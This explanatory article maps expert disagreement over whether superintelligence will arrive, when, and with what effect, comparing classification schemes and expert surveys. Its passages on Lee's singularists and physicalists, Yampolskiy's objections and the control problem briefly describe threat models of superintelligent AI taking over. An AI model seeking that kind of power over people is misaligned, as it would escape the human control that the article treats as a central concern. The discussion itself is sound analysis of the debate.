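# Will superintelligence arrive this century, never arrive, or make little difference? The division of expert opinion

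## What exactly do the experts disagree about?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best human minds in virtually every field. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines than people can. Those machines would then design even better ones, and Good called this process an intelligence explosion. For decades, the idea interested mainly a small circle of philosophers, computer scientists and novelists. Human-level AI is now a "concrete next-decade target" for many of the largest AI organisations, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might come after it.

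Experts hold three broad views: superintelligence will probably be built by 2100, it will never be built, or it will make little difference. Supporters of the first view point out that engineers can copy a digital mind, speed it up and give it more memory, none of which anyone can do to a brain, so they see no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. Others think nobody will ever build superintelligence. One critic quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) dismissed the fear of losing control of such machines as "blind faith unsupported by facts".

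The small-effect view is that even very capable AI will not change society much, or will change it no faster than earlier major technologies did. Its best-known phrase, "normal technology", comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously but allow that human-level AI may turn out this way, with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and gradual enough for societies to adapt.

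Someone can consistently believe both that superintelligence will arrive this century and that it will make little difference. A good part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

### Four terms

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and they do far worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

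Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom does. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it should do so perhaps ten times faster. A machine that far outperformed every living person but lagged behind a whole research field would meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs.

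Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the looser term, for AI that matches skilled or ordinary humans across most cognitive work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Genewein and colleagues use an easier standard, the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Other researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the "Levels of AGI" scheme, which grades a system separately on performance, breadth of abilities and autonomy rather than setting a single threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this scheme as the model of its type.

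Expert surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition has changed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as a machine able to do most of the jobs people do, and to do them no worse than an ordinary person would. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, defined it more strictly, as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", so respondents were not forecasting how many firms would use the machines.

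Unlike the first three terms, the fourth, transformative AI, describes consequences. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

An AI system can fit one of these terms without fitting the others. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a system reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments so well that technology advances as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution. That system would be transformative AI even if it could not wire a house. But failing at that one ordinary task would mean it was not HLMI in Grace and colleagues' sense, which requires "every task", and if it excelled only at science it would not be a superintelligence either. Conversely, a machine that outthinks everyone at everything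 would be a superintelligence, but it would not be transformative if its owners never let anybody use it.

Karnofsky thought the second case unlikely. He thought AI that met any of the capability definitions would probably be transformative too. People who hold the small-effect view don't think this is probable.

One could argue that AI at the end of 2026 meets the looser definitions of AGI, but no system yet does every task better and more cheaply than people. AI systems have proved new theorems and, in an example from Genewein and colleagues, translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called his company's GPT-6 Astra model the start of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026)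 that neither named a definition or a test. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), compares Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, with its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such uneven ability "jagged".

### Arrival, timing and effect

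Once the terms are defined, the dispute is about three questions: whether anyone will ever build superintelligence, when they will do it, and what effect it would have. Experts who say it will never arrive are answering the first question. Those who say it will arrive this century are answering the first two. Those who say it will make little difference are answering the third, and they can believe this even if they expect superintelligence next year.

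It matters to separate whether superintelligence will arrive from how much effect it would have, because two people can disagree on both questions and still make the same overall forecast. Suppose Anna thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of having a large effect within the century. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance of a large effect this century. Ben thinks arrival is only 50% likely but a large effect is 80% likely if it happens, which also gives 40%.

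| | No superintelligence by 2100 | Arrives, small effect | Arrives, large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Ben | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Anna and Ben would think they agreed if asked only for the total, because both put the chance that superintelligence will arrive this century and remake society at 40%. But Anna puts the chance of arrival at 80% and the chance that it would then remake society at 50%, while Ben's estimates are 50% and 80%. News about either question would therefore push their totals apart. If a laboratory unveiled a genuine superintelligence and neither of them revised the second estimate, Anna's total would rise to 50% and Ben's to 80%. If a discovery instead showed that superintelligence was certain to remake society, Anna's would rise to 80% and Ben's to only 50%.

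The example leaves out two things. The first is that the effect depends on when superintelligence arrives. Anna's 50% chance of a large effect, given arrival, might be an average. She might put 50% on arrival by 2050 and 30% on arrival in the following half-century. Early arrival leaves decades for the consequences, so she gives it a 60% chance of a large effect before 2100, but gives late arrival only one in three. Early arrival then contributes 30 percentage points and late arrival 10, which add up to her 40%. So experts who disagree only about timing can seem to disagree about the effect too.

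The other omission is AI that falls short of superintelligence. The term "transformative AI" caught on partly because, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) explains, some systems might transform society without human-level cognitive abilities. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that, if superintelligence does not come, lesser AI has an even chance of transforming the century anyway. Anna gives a 20% chance that superintelligence does not come, so she must add half of that to her total, and Ben must add half of his 50%. Her total rises to 50% and his to 65%, so they agreed before only because they had left out lesser AI. Someone can therefore be sure superintelligence will never exist and still expect AI to transform society.

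### Never, not yet, and not this way

People often use "never" for much weaker claims, such as "not this century". Someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 90% chance by 2500 doubts that it will arrive this century but expects it to arrive eventually. Karnofsky quotes a similar remark from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said of AI that turns evil, "Maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now". Ng was talking about danger in particular, and he suggested a very long wait without saying "never".

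"Not by current methods" is an even weaker claim, and it implies neither of the other two. A researcher may be convinced that today's language models are a dead end and still expect a better approach to succeed by 2045. Genewein and colleagues allow for both. They think the current approach could reach its limits by the end of this decade, and they list a change of approach among four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence.

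Even among people known for saying superintelligence will never arrive, few seem to rule it out completely. According to *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, most of those who doubt that superintelligence can exist give it a very small probability, usually not zero. These skeptics typically also accept that a superintelligence could do harm if it existed, so doubting that it will arrive does not imply believing it would be safe.

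Superintelligence might never arrive because it is impossible, or because people decline to build it or lose the means to. Grace and colleagues asked experts to predict HLMI assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". An expert who expects a war or a worldwide ban could therefore give an early date and still think HLMI will probably never be built.

### Little effect and slow effect

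The small-effect view also combines two claims, one about the size of the eventual change and one about its speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, reviews research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. Fifteen years after that adoption, an observer might have called the effect small, though it eventually proved large.

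Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters tend to treat as one: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. It is unclear how long the gaps between these events will be for AI. They note that software can reach users almost instantly, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. But signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power, so the ChatGPT figure shows how quickly people can get access to AI more than how quickly AI will have measurable effects.

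Predictions about the size of AI's impact also need a standard of comparison. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Karnofsky wrote, has stressed that by "transformative" it means something far larger than what people usually mean by transformative technologies or a "fourth industrial revolution". Someone who expects AI to matter as much as the internet is predicting a huge change by everyday standards but a small one by Karnofsky's. Two people using these different standards can argue without noticing that they expect the same thing.

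### Who counts as an expert

Surveys mostly go to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 who had recently published in at least one of six leading venues. They acknowledged that these respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may know little about the non-technical forces that shape the technology's course. Machine-learning researchers know about whether existing methods are still improving and where they fail, but their work doesn't cover how a hospital or a tax office would use the result.

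Economists study how technologies change output, wages and employment, but they usually have to take the technology itself as given. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right, because the researcher is forecasting a capability and the economist is forecasting its consequences.

Professional forecasters have a checked record, which neither group has. Superforecasters are people who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, but mostly on well-specified questions that are settled within months or a few years. Sarma and colleagues warn that such accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented event. In one tournament, superforecasters and subject specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion. Philosophers such as Bostrom supplied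 much of the debate's vocabulary and are the natural people to ask whether a machine could in principle have a mind better than ours, but their training gives them no special insight into chip production or what will happen by 2040.

Company leaders, unlike outsiders, see unreleased models and know their companies' spending plans. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some of these leaders expected AGI within one to four years. The leaders also raise money on that expectation. Brockman knows Astra better than almost any of his critics, but he also has more to gain than they do from the use of the term "AGI", and both facts affect how much weight his judgment deserves.

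Even among AI researchers, views seem to vary by employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to do a growing share of AI research, but the academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that explosive growth would follow. It is impossible to tell why from 25 interviews. The company researchers may have seen something the academics had not, or they may have joined the companies because they already expected explosive growth.

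## How have writers sorted the opposing views?

Few of the writers who have classified the views in this debate did so by whether superintelligence will arrive, when, and with what effect. Most used categories drawn from the subject they were arguing about, such as the steps of a philosophical argument or the danger of losing control of the machines. So the same opinions can make someone a skeptic in one scheme and a believer in another.

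### Where the argument for superintelligence could fail

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was wrong. He used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, meaning machines as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that, by Good's reasoning, AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Every step carries the condition "absent defeaters", that is, as long as nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

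Chalmers then sorted the ways this could fail. One type is a structural obstacle, where gains in an ability don't keep producing further gains for long enough. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or each gain might lead to a smaller one. Chalmers thought shrinking gains were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type. If a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% above where they started. If every generation instead gains 10%, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers used a hundredfold increase as an example of what superintelligence might require.

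The philosopher David Thorstad raises an obstacle of this kind in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), where he argues that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will *quickly* become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect superintelligence to arrive slowly.

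A correlation obstacle would arise if machines kept improving their own ability in one area, such as programming, without getting much better at others, such as science or making peace. Manifestation obstacles arise when people or machines could take the next step but don't, because of a war, an energy shortage, a ban or lack of interest. Chalmers thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious, especially those that concern motives. He once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether their government might try to prevent an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

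This is still a very useful way to sort doubts about arrival, since it forces a skeptic to be specific. It is much looser about timing. "Before long" means within centuries, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2250 accepts the premise, although Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at over one-half. He also takes for granted that superintelligence would have an enormous impact, so his scheme has no place for the small-effect view. The correlation obstacle comes closest to that view, because a machine that excelled only at programming might leave much of life unchanged.

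### When will it come, and will it be good?

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) sorted people rather than objections, according to when they expect superhuman AI and whether they think it will be a good thing. Digital utopians expect it this century and welcome it. Techno-skeptics think it is centuries away and not worth worrying about now. Members of the beneficial-AI movement, including Tegmark, think it could well come this century but that a good outcome will take work.

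Anyone who asks whether superintelligence will be good more or less assumes that it will matter. An economist who expects it in 2060, followed by a modest rise in growth, fits none of the three camps. The label "techno-skeptic" also covers fewer people than it seems to. *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human Mind* (Hurt, 2022) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who fits the label well because he thought the field was probably "a few hundred years" less advanced than most people believed. It also quotes Shane Saunderson, a robotics engineer who called himself "a bit bearish" but said only that human-like intelligence was more than ten years away. Plenty of people in the beneficial-AI movement would have agreed with him.

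In the same article Tegmark calls AGI "pretty inevitable" unless humans wipe themselves out first. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, which he founded, lists as myths both the claim that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century and the claim that we know it won't. Tegmark's remark is consistent with that page because it gives no date for AGI's arrival.

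On its page about superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute rejects only certainty, so someone who puts the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 80% can accept the page, and so can someone who puts it at 5%. The Institute directly rebuts only the claim that superintelligence is physically impossible, arguing that a brain is an arrangement of quarks and electrons and that no law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement. The website AI Myths, in *Superintelligence is coming soon*, challenges confident believers but not confident disbelievers.

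### Sorting by danger

In 2023, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, distinguished "singularists" from "physicalists" in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He describes singularists as convinced that a superintelligent AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, so their priority is to give it the right goals. Physicalists, including Lee, reply that nobody can run the world without workers, factories and raw materials, so the priority is to keep those under human control. He gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible but couldn't build one in his garage. The project that built it employed tens of thousands of people.

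Lee's two camps disagree about how intelligence turns into power, but neither doubts that very intelligent machines are coming. Lee himself finds an intelligence explosion "entirely plausible" and thinks a takeover, if it happened at all, would take decades. His scheme therefore has no place for people who think superintelligence will never exist. It also leaves out effects other than AI seizing power. A physicalist who thinks AI can't do that may still expect it to put half the world out of work.

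Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, covered a much wider range of views in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He collected more than thirty objections to worrying about AI and grouped them under priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and a miscellaneous heading. "Too Far" is an objection about priorities, "Superintelligence is Impossible" is a technical one, and "Let the Smarter Beings Win" is an ethical one. People who want the smarter beings to win must believe that superintelligence can exist and would have enormous effects, so they disagree with those who call it impossible. Both views are on the list because both groups oppose efforts to protect humanity from superintelligence.

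The list even includes "AI Can't be Safe", the view that nobody can solve the control problem and that research on it is wasted effort. Yampolskiy uses a separate term, "AI safety skeptic", for people who accept the danger but doubt that safe AI is achievable, and who may fear superintelligence more than anyone else in the debate.

In *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sorted the objections again, by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "Something is Impossible Illusion". These headings are useful for preparing a rebuttal, but they don't help a reader find out whether superintelligence is a long way off, because they already label that view an illusion. The survey also distinguishes, more fairly, between denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, and skeptics, who accept some danger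 but doubt how large it is.

### Dividing the debate in two

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) sort the views by whether AI will transform society rather than by how dangerous it is. They point out that this question comes logically before whether the transformation will be good. They call people who answer yes "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They trace the split to disagreements about whether intelligence must be biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up. In their account, technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, but if innovations multiply faster, the result is something like the singularity, the runaway growth that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects in the mid-2040s.

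Each camp has a strong and a weak form, but "strong" means something different in each camp. A strong transformationalist such as Kurzweil is certain of the future. Among strong skeptics, Fisher and Severini include the philosopher John Searle, who denied that a program could have a mind, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his analysis of AI to the next ten years. We can infer very little about 2100 from that analysis, and grouping Acemoglu with Searle wrongly treats his refusal to forecast that far ahead as a prediction.

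Fisher and Severini also say that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially, which seems too strong. Chalmers distrusted extrapolation from hardware trends but still thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, because evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight and engineers might one day copy a brain. He needed something like steady proportional gains only for the later step to superintelligence.

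Like Fisher and Severini, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast two worldviews in *AI as Normal Technology*, but they divide opinion differently. They set their own view, that AI is a technology in the same sense as electricity or the internet, against the view of everybody who treats AI as "akin to a separate species", whether with hope or dread. This groups Tegmark's digital utopians with the beneficial-AI movement, though the two groups disagree about whether a good outcome will come by itself.

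Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis describes AI today, predicts the foreseeable future and prescribes how to treat AI. Readers need not accept all of it. One critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, but also thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. A choice between two worldviews can't show that this critic agrees with them about the next decade but disagrees about the eventual size of the change.

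The word "normal" adds to the difficulty, because people hear it as "minor". A reviewer for the law site Jotwell predicted that the phrase would lead to "constructive misinterpretation".

The rival worldview is usually called *AI 2027*, after a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* contrasts that scenario with Kapoor's position and reports that he and Narayanan expect effects over decades, not months, and reject superintelligence as a framework. According to daily.dev's summary of their later guide to the essay, they find a middle ground hard to reach because the two sides start from different assumptions about what causes social change. That may be true of the people who write manifestos for each side, but many others hold opinions from both, including the critic who accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labor market in 2035.

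### Speed, scale and direction

The philosopher Dan Williams comes closest to keeping the questions apart. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, an essay from November, breaks what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims:

- Imminent recursive self-improvement: within a few years, AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically.
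- Imminent superintelligence: this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- Imminent transformation: superintelligence will change the world radically very soon after it arrives, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

Separating the claims lets a person doubt one without rejecting the others. Someone might expect AI to automate AI research by 2029 but doubt that the resulting AI will outthink everyone at everything. Someone else might expect superintelligence on schedule but doubt that electricity grids or courts will change much faster than they do now.

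Williams is drawn to a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible skeptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and don't dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete. They don't confidently predict that deep learning, the method behind these systems, is about to stall, or suppose that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy. Williams names the psychologist Steven Pinker and Narayanan among the people who hold such a view. One of their reasons is that a prediction of the largest and fastest change in history within a few years needs very good evidence, because events on that scale almost never happen.

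Williams finds none of the skeptical arguments he knows conclusive. At most, he argues, they show that the superintelligence perspective is wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than it predicts, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual. The best of the arguments are still consistent with the direction of change it predicts.

This improves on dividing people into believers and skeptics, but "direction" is an easy test to pass. A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold acceleration. Someone who expects AI to make progress only 10% faster also agrees about the direction, but expects the same progress to take about 91 years, which for most practical purposes is the small-effect view. Williams's definition also partly assumes his conclusion. He requires a responsible skeptic to accept that machines could in principle do whatever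 humans do, which excludes the most direct argument for the never view before he weighs the rest. He may be right to exclude it, but doing so requires a separate argument about minds and machines.

In the table, "open" means that people in the camp can disagree on the question.

| Scheme | Camp | Arrival | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Proponents | Yes, absent defeaters | Within centuries | Enormous |
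| | Opponents | No explosion; slow arrival open | Open | Open |
| Tegmark | Digital utopians | Yes | This century | Large and good |
| | Techno-skeptics | Open | Not for centuries | Open |
| | Beneficial-AI movement | Likely | Perhaps this century | Large; good only with work |
| Understanding AI | Singularists | Yes | Open | AI could quickly take over |
| | Physicalists | Plausible | Open | Any takeover would be slow |
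| Yampolskiy | Risk skeptics | Open | Open | Open; they doubt the danger or the value of safety work |
| Fisher and Severini | Transformationalists | Yes, for AGI | Soon | Profound |
| | Skeptics | Open | Open | Below expectations, or unpredictable |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Normal technology | They reject the framework | Effects over decades | Gradual, but can be large |
| | Separate species | Potentially | Open | Utopian or dystopian |
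| Williams | Superintelligence perspective | Yes | Within years | Radical and almost immediate |
| | Responsible skeptics | Possible in principle | Later | Slower and smaller |

### Two common mistakes

The word "skeptic" appears throughout these schemes, and people often assume that a skeptic on one question is a skeptic on another. The most common mistake is to treat doubt about danger as doubt about arrival. Lee could easily be misread this way, because his article against fears of an AI takeover accepts most of the story about how superintelligence would come about. So could Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning. Yampolskiy quotes him as arguing that evolution gave humans their drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build such a drive into AI. That argument applies to a machine of any intelligence. Yet it is grouped with "Superintelligence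 is Impossible" under technical objections, so anyone who tallied technical objectors would wrongly count LeCun among those who think superintelligence will never arrive.

In 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened a panel whose members reported overall skepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy gives the panel as an example immediately after introducing the term "AI Risk Deniers". But the members could have held all these doubts and still expected machines to surpass people gradually and under supervision.

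People also mistake doubt about timing for doubt about danger. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to the institute, Ng does care about AI safety, but he expects superintelligence to take longer to arrive and so gives priority to nearer problems. Readers who know only the Mars remark may conclude that he doesn't care.

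The other common mistake is to treat doubt about language models as the never view. Suppose a researcher gives language models a 10% chance of leading to superintelligence by 2100, but thinks that, if they fail, some other method has a 60% chance. Her total is 10% plus 60% of the remaining 90%, or 64%, so she holds the arrival view. The computer scientist Erik Larson is easy to misread for the same reason. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite his argument that researchers have neglected the hard work AGI requires in favor of practical applications, so no clear path to it exists at present. That is a reason to expect delay, but it supports the never view only if combined with a further argument that nobody will find a path.

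The confusion is older than language models. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could ever reproduce human thought. Chalmers replied that superintelligence need not be a conventional computer, so their arguments don't show that it will never arrive. Penrose thought the brain relied on unusual quantum processes, which engineers might learn to use in a device. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, as the AI programs of his day did, but his argument did not rule out machines built from networks of simple connected units, as today's language models are.

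## How many experts hold each view?

Nobody seems to have run a large survey asking AI experts which of the three views they hold. Survey organisers usually ask when AI will match people at their work, and sometimes how much it will change society, so we have to infer support for each view from those answers. Most experts appear to expect human-level AI before 2100, and very few say it will never exist. They give superintelligence this century a lower chance, which is harder to estimate but is probably around half or higher. The best figure for the small-effect view comes from a panel of experts who gave, on average, a chance of about 30% that AI will matter less by 2040 than electricity did. That average doesn't tell us how many of them hold the view.

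### Human-level AI by 2100

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He asked how many years computers would take to show "intelligence at adult human level". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives the results he published in 1973: nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% twenty, 19% fifty and 25% more than fifty. These figures add up to 62%, so we don't know what the other 38% thought.

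Later polls took place at small conferences. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 people gave an even chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a person in conversation. At another conference in 2011, a group of 35 gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2050.

To get a broader sample, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI and often distrusted big claims about easy progress. The second had attended conferences on AGI and was committed to building it. The other two were members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI (here, a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human), or ticked a box marked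 "never". They also estimated how likely superintelligence was to arrive within 30 years of HLMI.

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
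| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

All the figures are medians, so half the answers were lower and half were higher. People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, which helps explain why the overall date for an even chance is ten years earlier than the most-cited authors' date. But this makes little difference to the forecast for this century, because the median date for a 90% chance of HLMI was before 2100 in every group. The average date for an even chance was 2081, much later than the median of 2040, because some people chose dates in the distant future (the form accepted any year up to 5000).

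AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the project's page on its latest survey, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. All of them had published at leading AI venues. The questions in the first three rounds were almost identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so it makes sense to compare the results.

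In the 2016 survey, researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Their forecast had barely changed by 2022, when the date was 2060. By October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. Grace and colleagues calculated these dates by asking each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. About 15% of the people they contacted took part.

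In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked 774 of the respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, rather than every *task*, as in the HLMI question. The even-chance date was 2116, much later than for tasks. Judging by their answers about tasks, the researchers think human-level AI will probably arrive this century, but their answers about occupations imply that it probably won't. It is hard to see how machines could do every task decades before they could do every job, so some of the gap presumably comes from the wording.

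The researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Their individual forecasts varied widely, but when Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of the typical AI researcher, 44% said "Not much" and only 10% said "A lot".

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the report until September 2026. According to its title, researchers expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought", but they were still too cautious about mathematics. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The survey predates the past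 two years of progress, so many of the researchers have probably changed their minds.

### The 2026 panel

More recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and its results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

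The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (someone better than nine in ten of their colleagues) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the same article describes the standard as "top human performance", which is stricter, but the detailed definition is the one to use when interpreting the answers.

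The median expert put the chance at 80%. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely. To get the overall chance by a given year, we multiply the chance under that assumption by 80%, which gives 40% for 2050.

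| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, and the expert who gave the median probability may not have given the median date.

LEAP's AGI is in most respects an easier target than the 2023 survey's HLMI, because it needn't do physical work, needn't manage every task and can cost more than a human. It is a little odd, then, that the 2026 experts' date for an even chance of AGI was about ten years later than the 2023 researchers' date for HLMI. One possible reason is that LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. Another is that its members were predicting when most of the panel would agree that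 AGI exists, and agreement might take years. The institute has already had to correct its account of a different LEAP question in which people also predicted the panel's verdict, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

The experts also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Sarma and colleagues cite the panel's 2025 results on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at about 30% or less.

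### From human level to superintelligence

A machine could meet LEAP's definition of AGI and still be worse than the best human in every field, so an 80% chance of AGI does not imply an 80% chance of superintelligence. To estimate how many experts hold the arrival view, we need to know what they think would happen after AGI.

Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines would be, once HLMI existed, to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%, so most respondents doubted that superintelligence would follow almost at once but thought it likely within a generation. The most-cited authors gave lower medians, 5% and 50%.

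The most-cited authors gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2070 and superintelligence a 50% chance within 30 years of HLMI. Multiplying these gives a rough estimate of at least a 45% chance of superintelligence by 2100. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because HLMI might arrive well before 2070 and leave more time for superintelligence to follow. For the whole sample, the same calculation gives at least 68% by 2105. Both estimates assume that superintelligence is equally likely to follow whenever HLMI arrives, and both leave out the people who ticked "never".

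AI Impacts asked similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the median respondent put a 10% chance on AI being vastly better than humans at all professions two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance on this after 30 years. If there is an even chance of HLMI by 2047, these answers imply at least a 30% chance of something like superintelligence by 2077. The chance by 2100 must be higher, but we can't tell by how much from these numbers.

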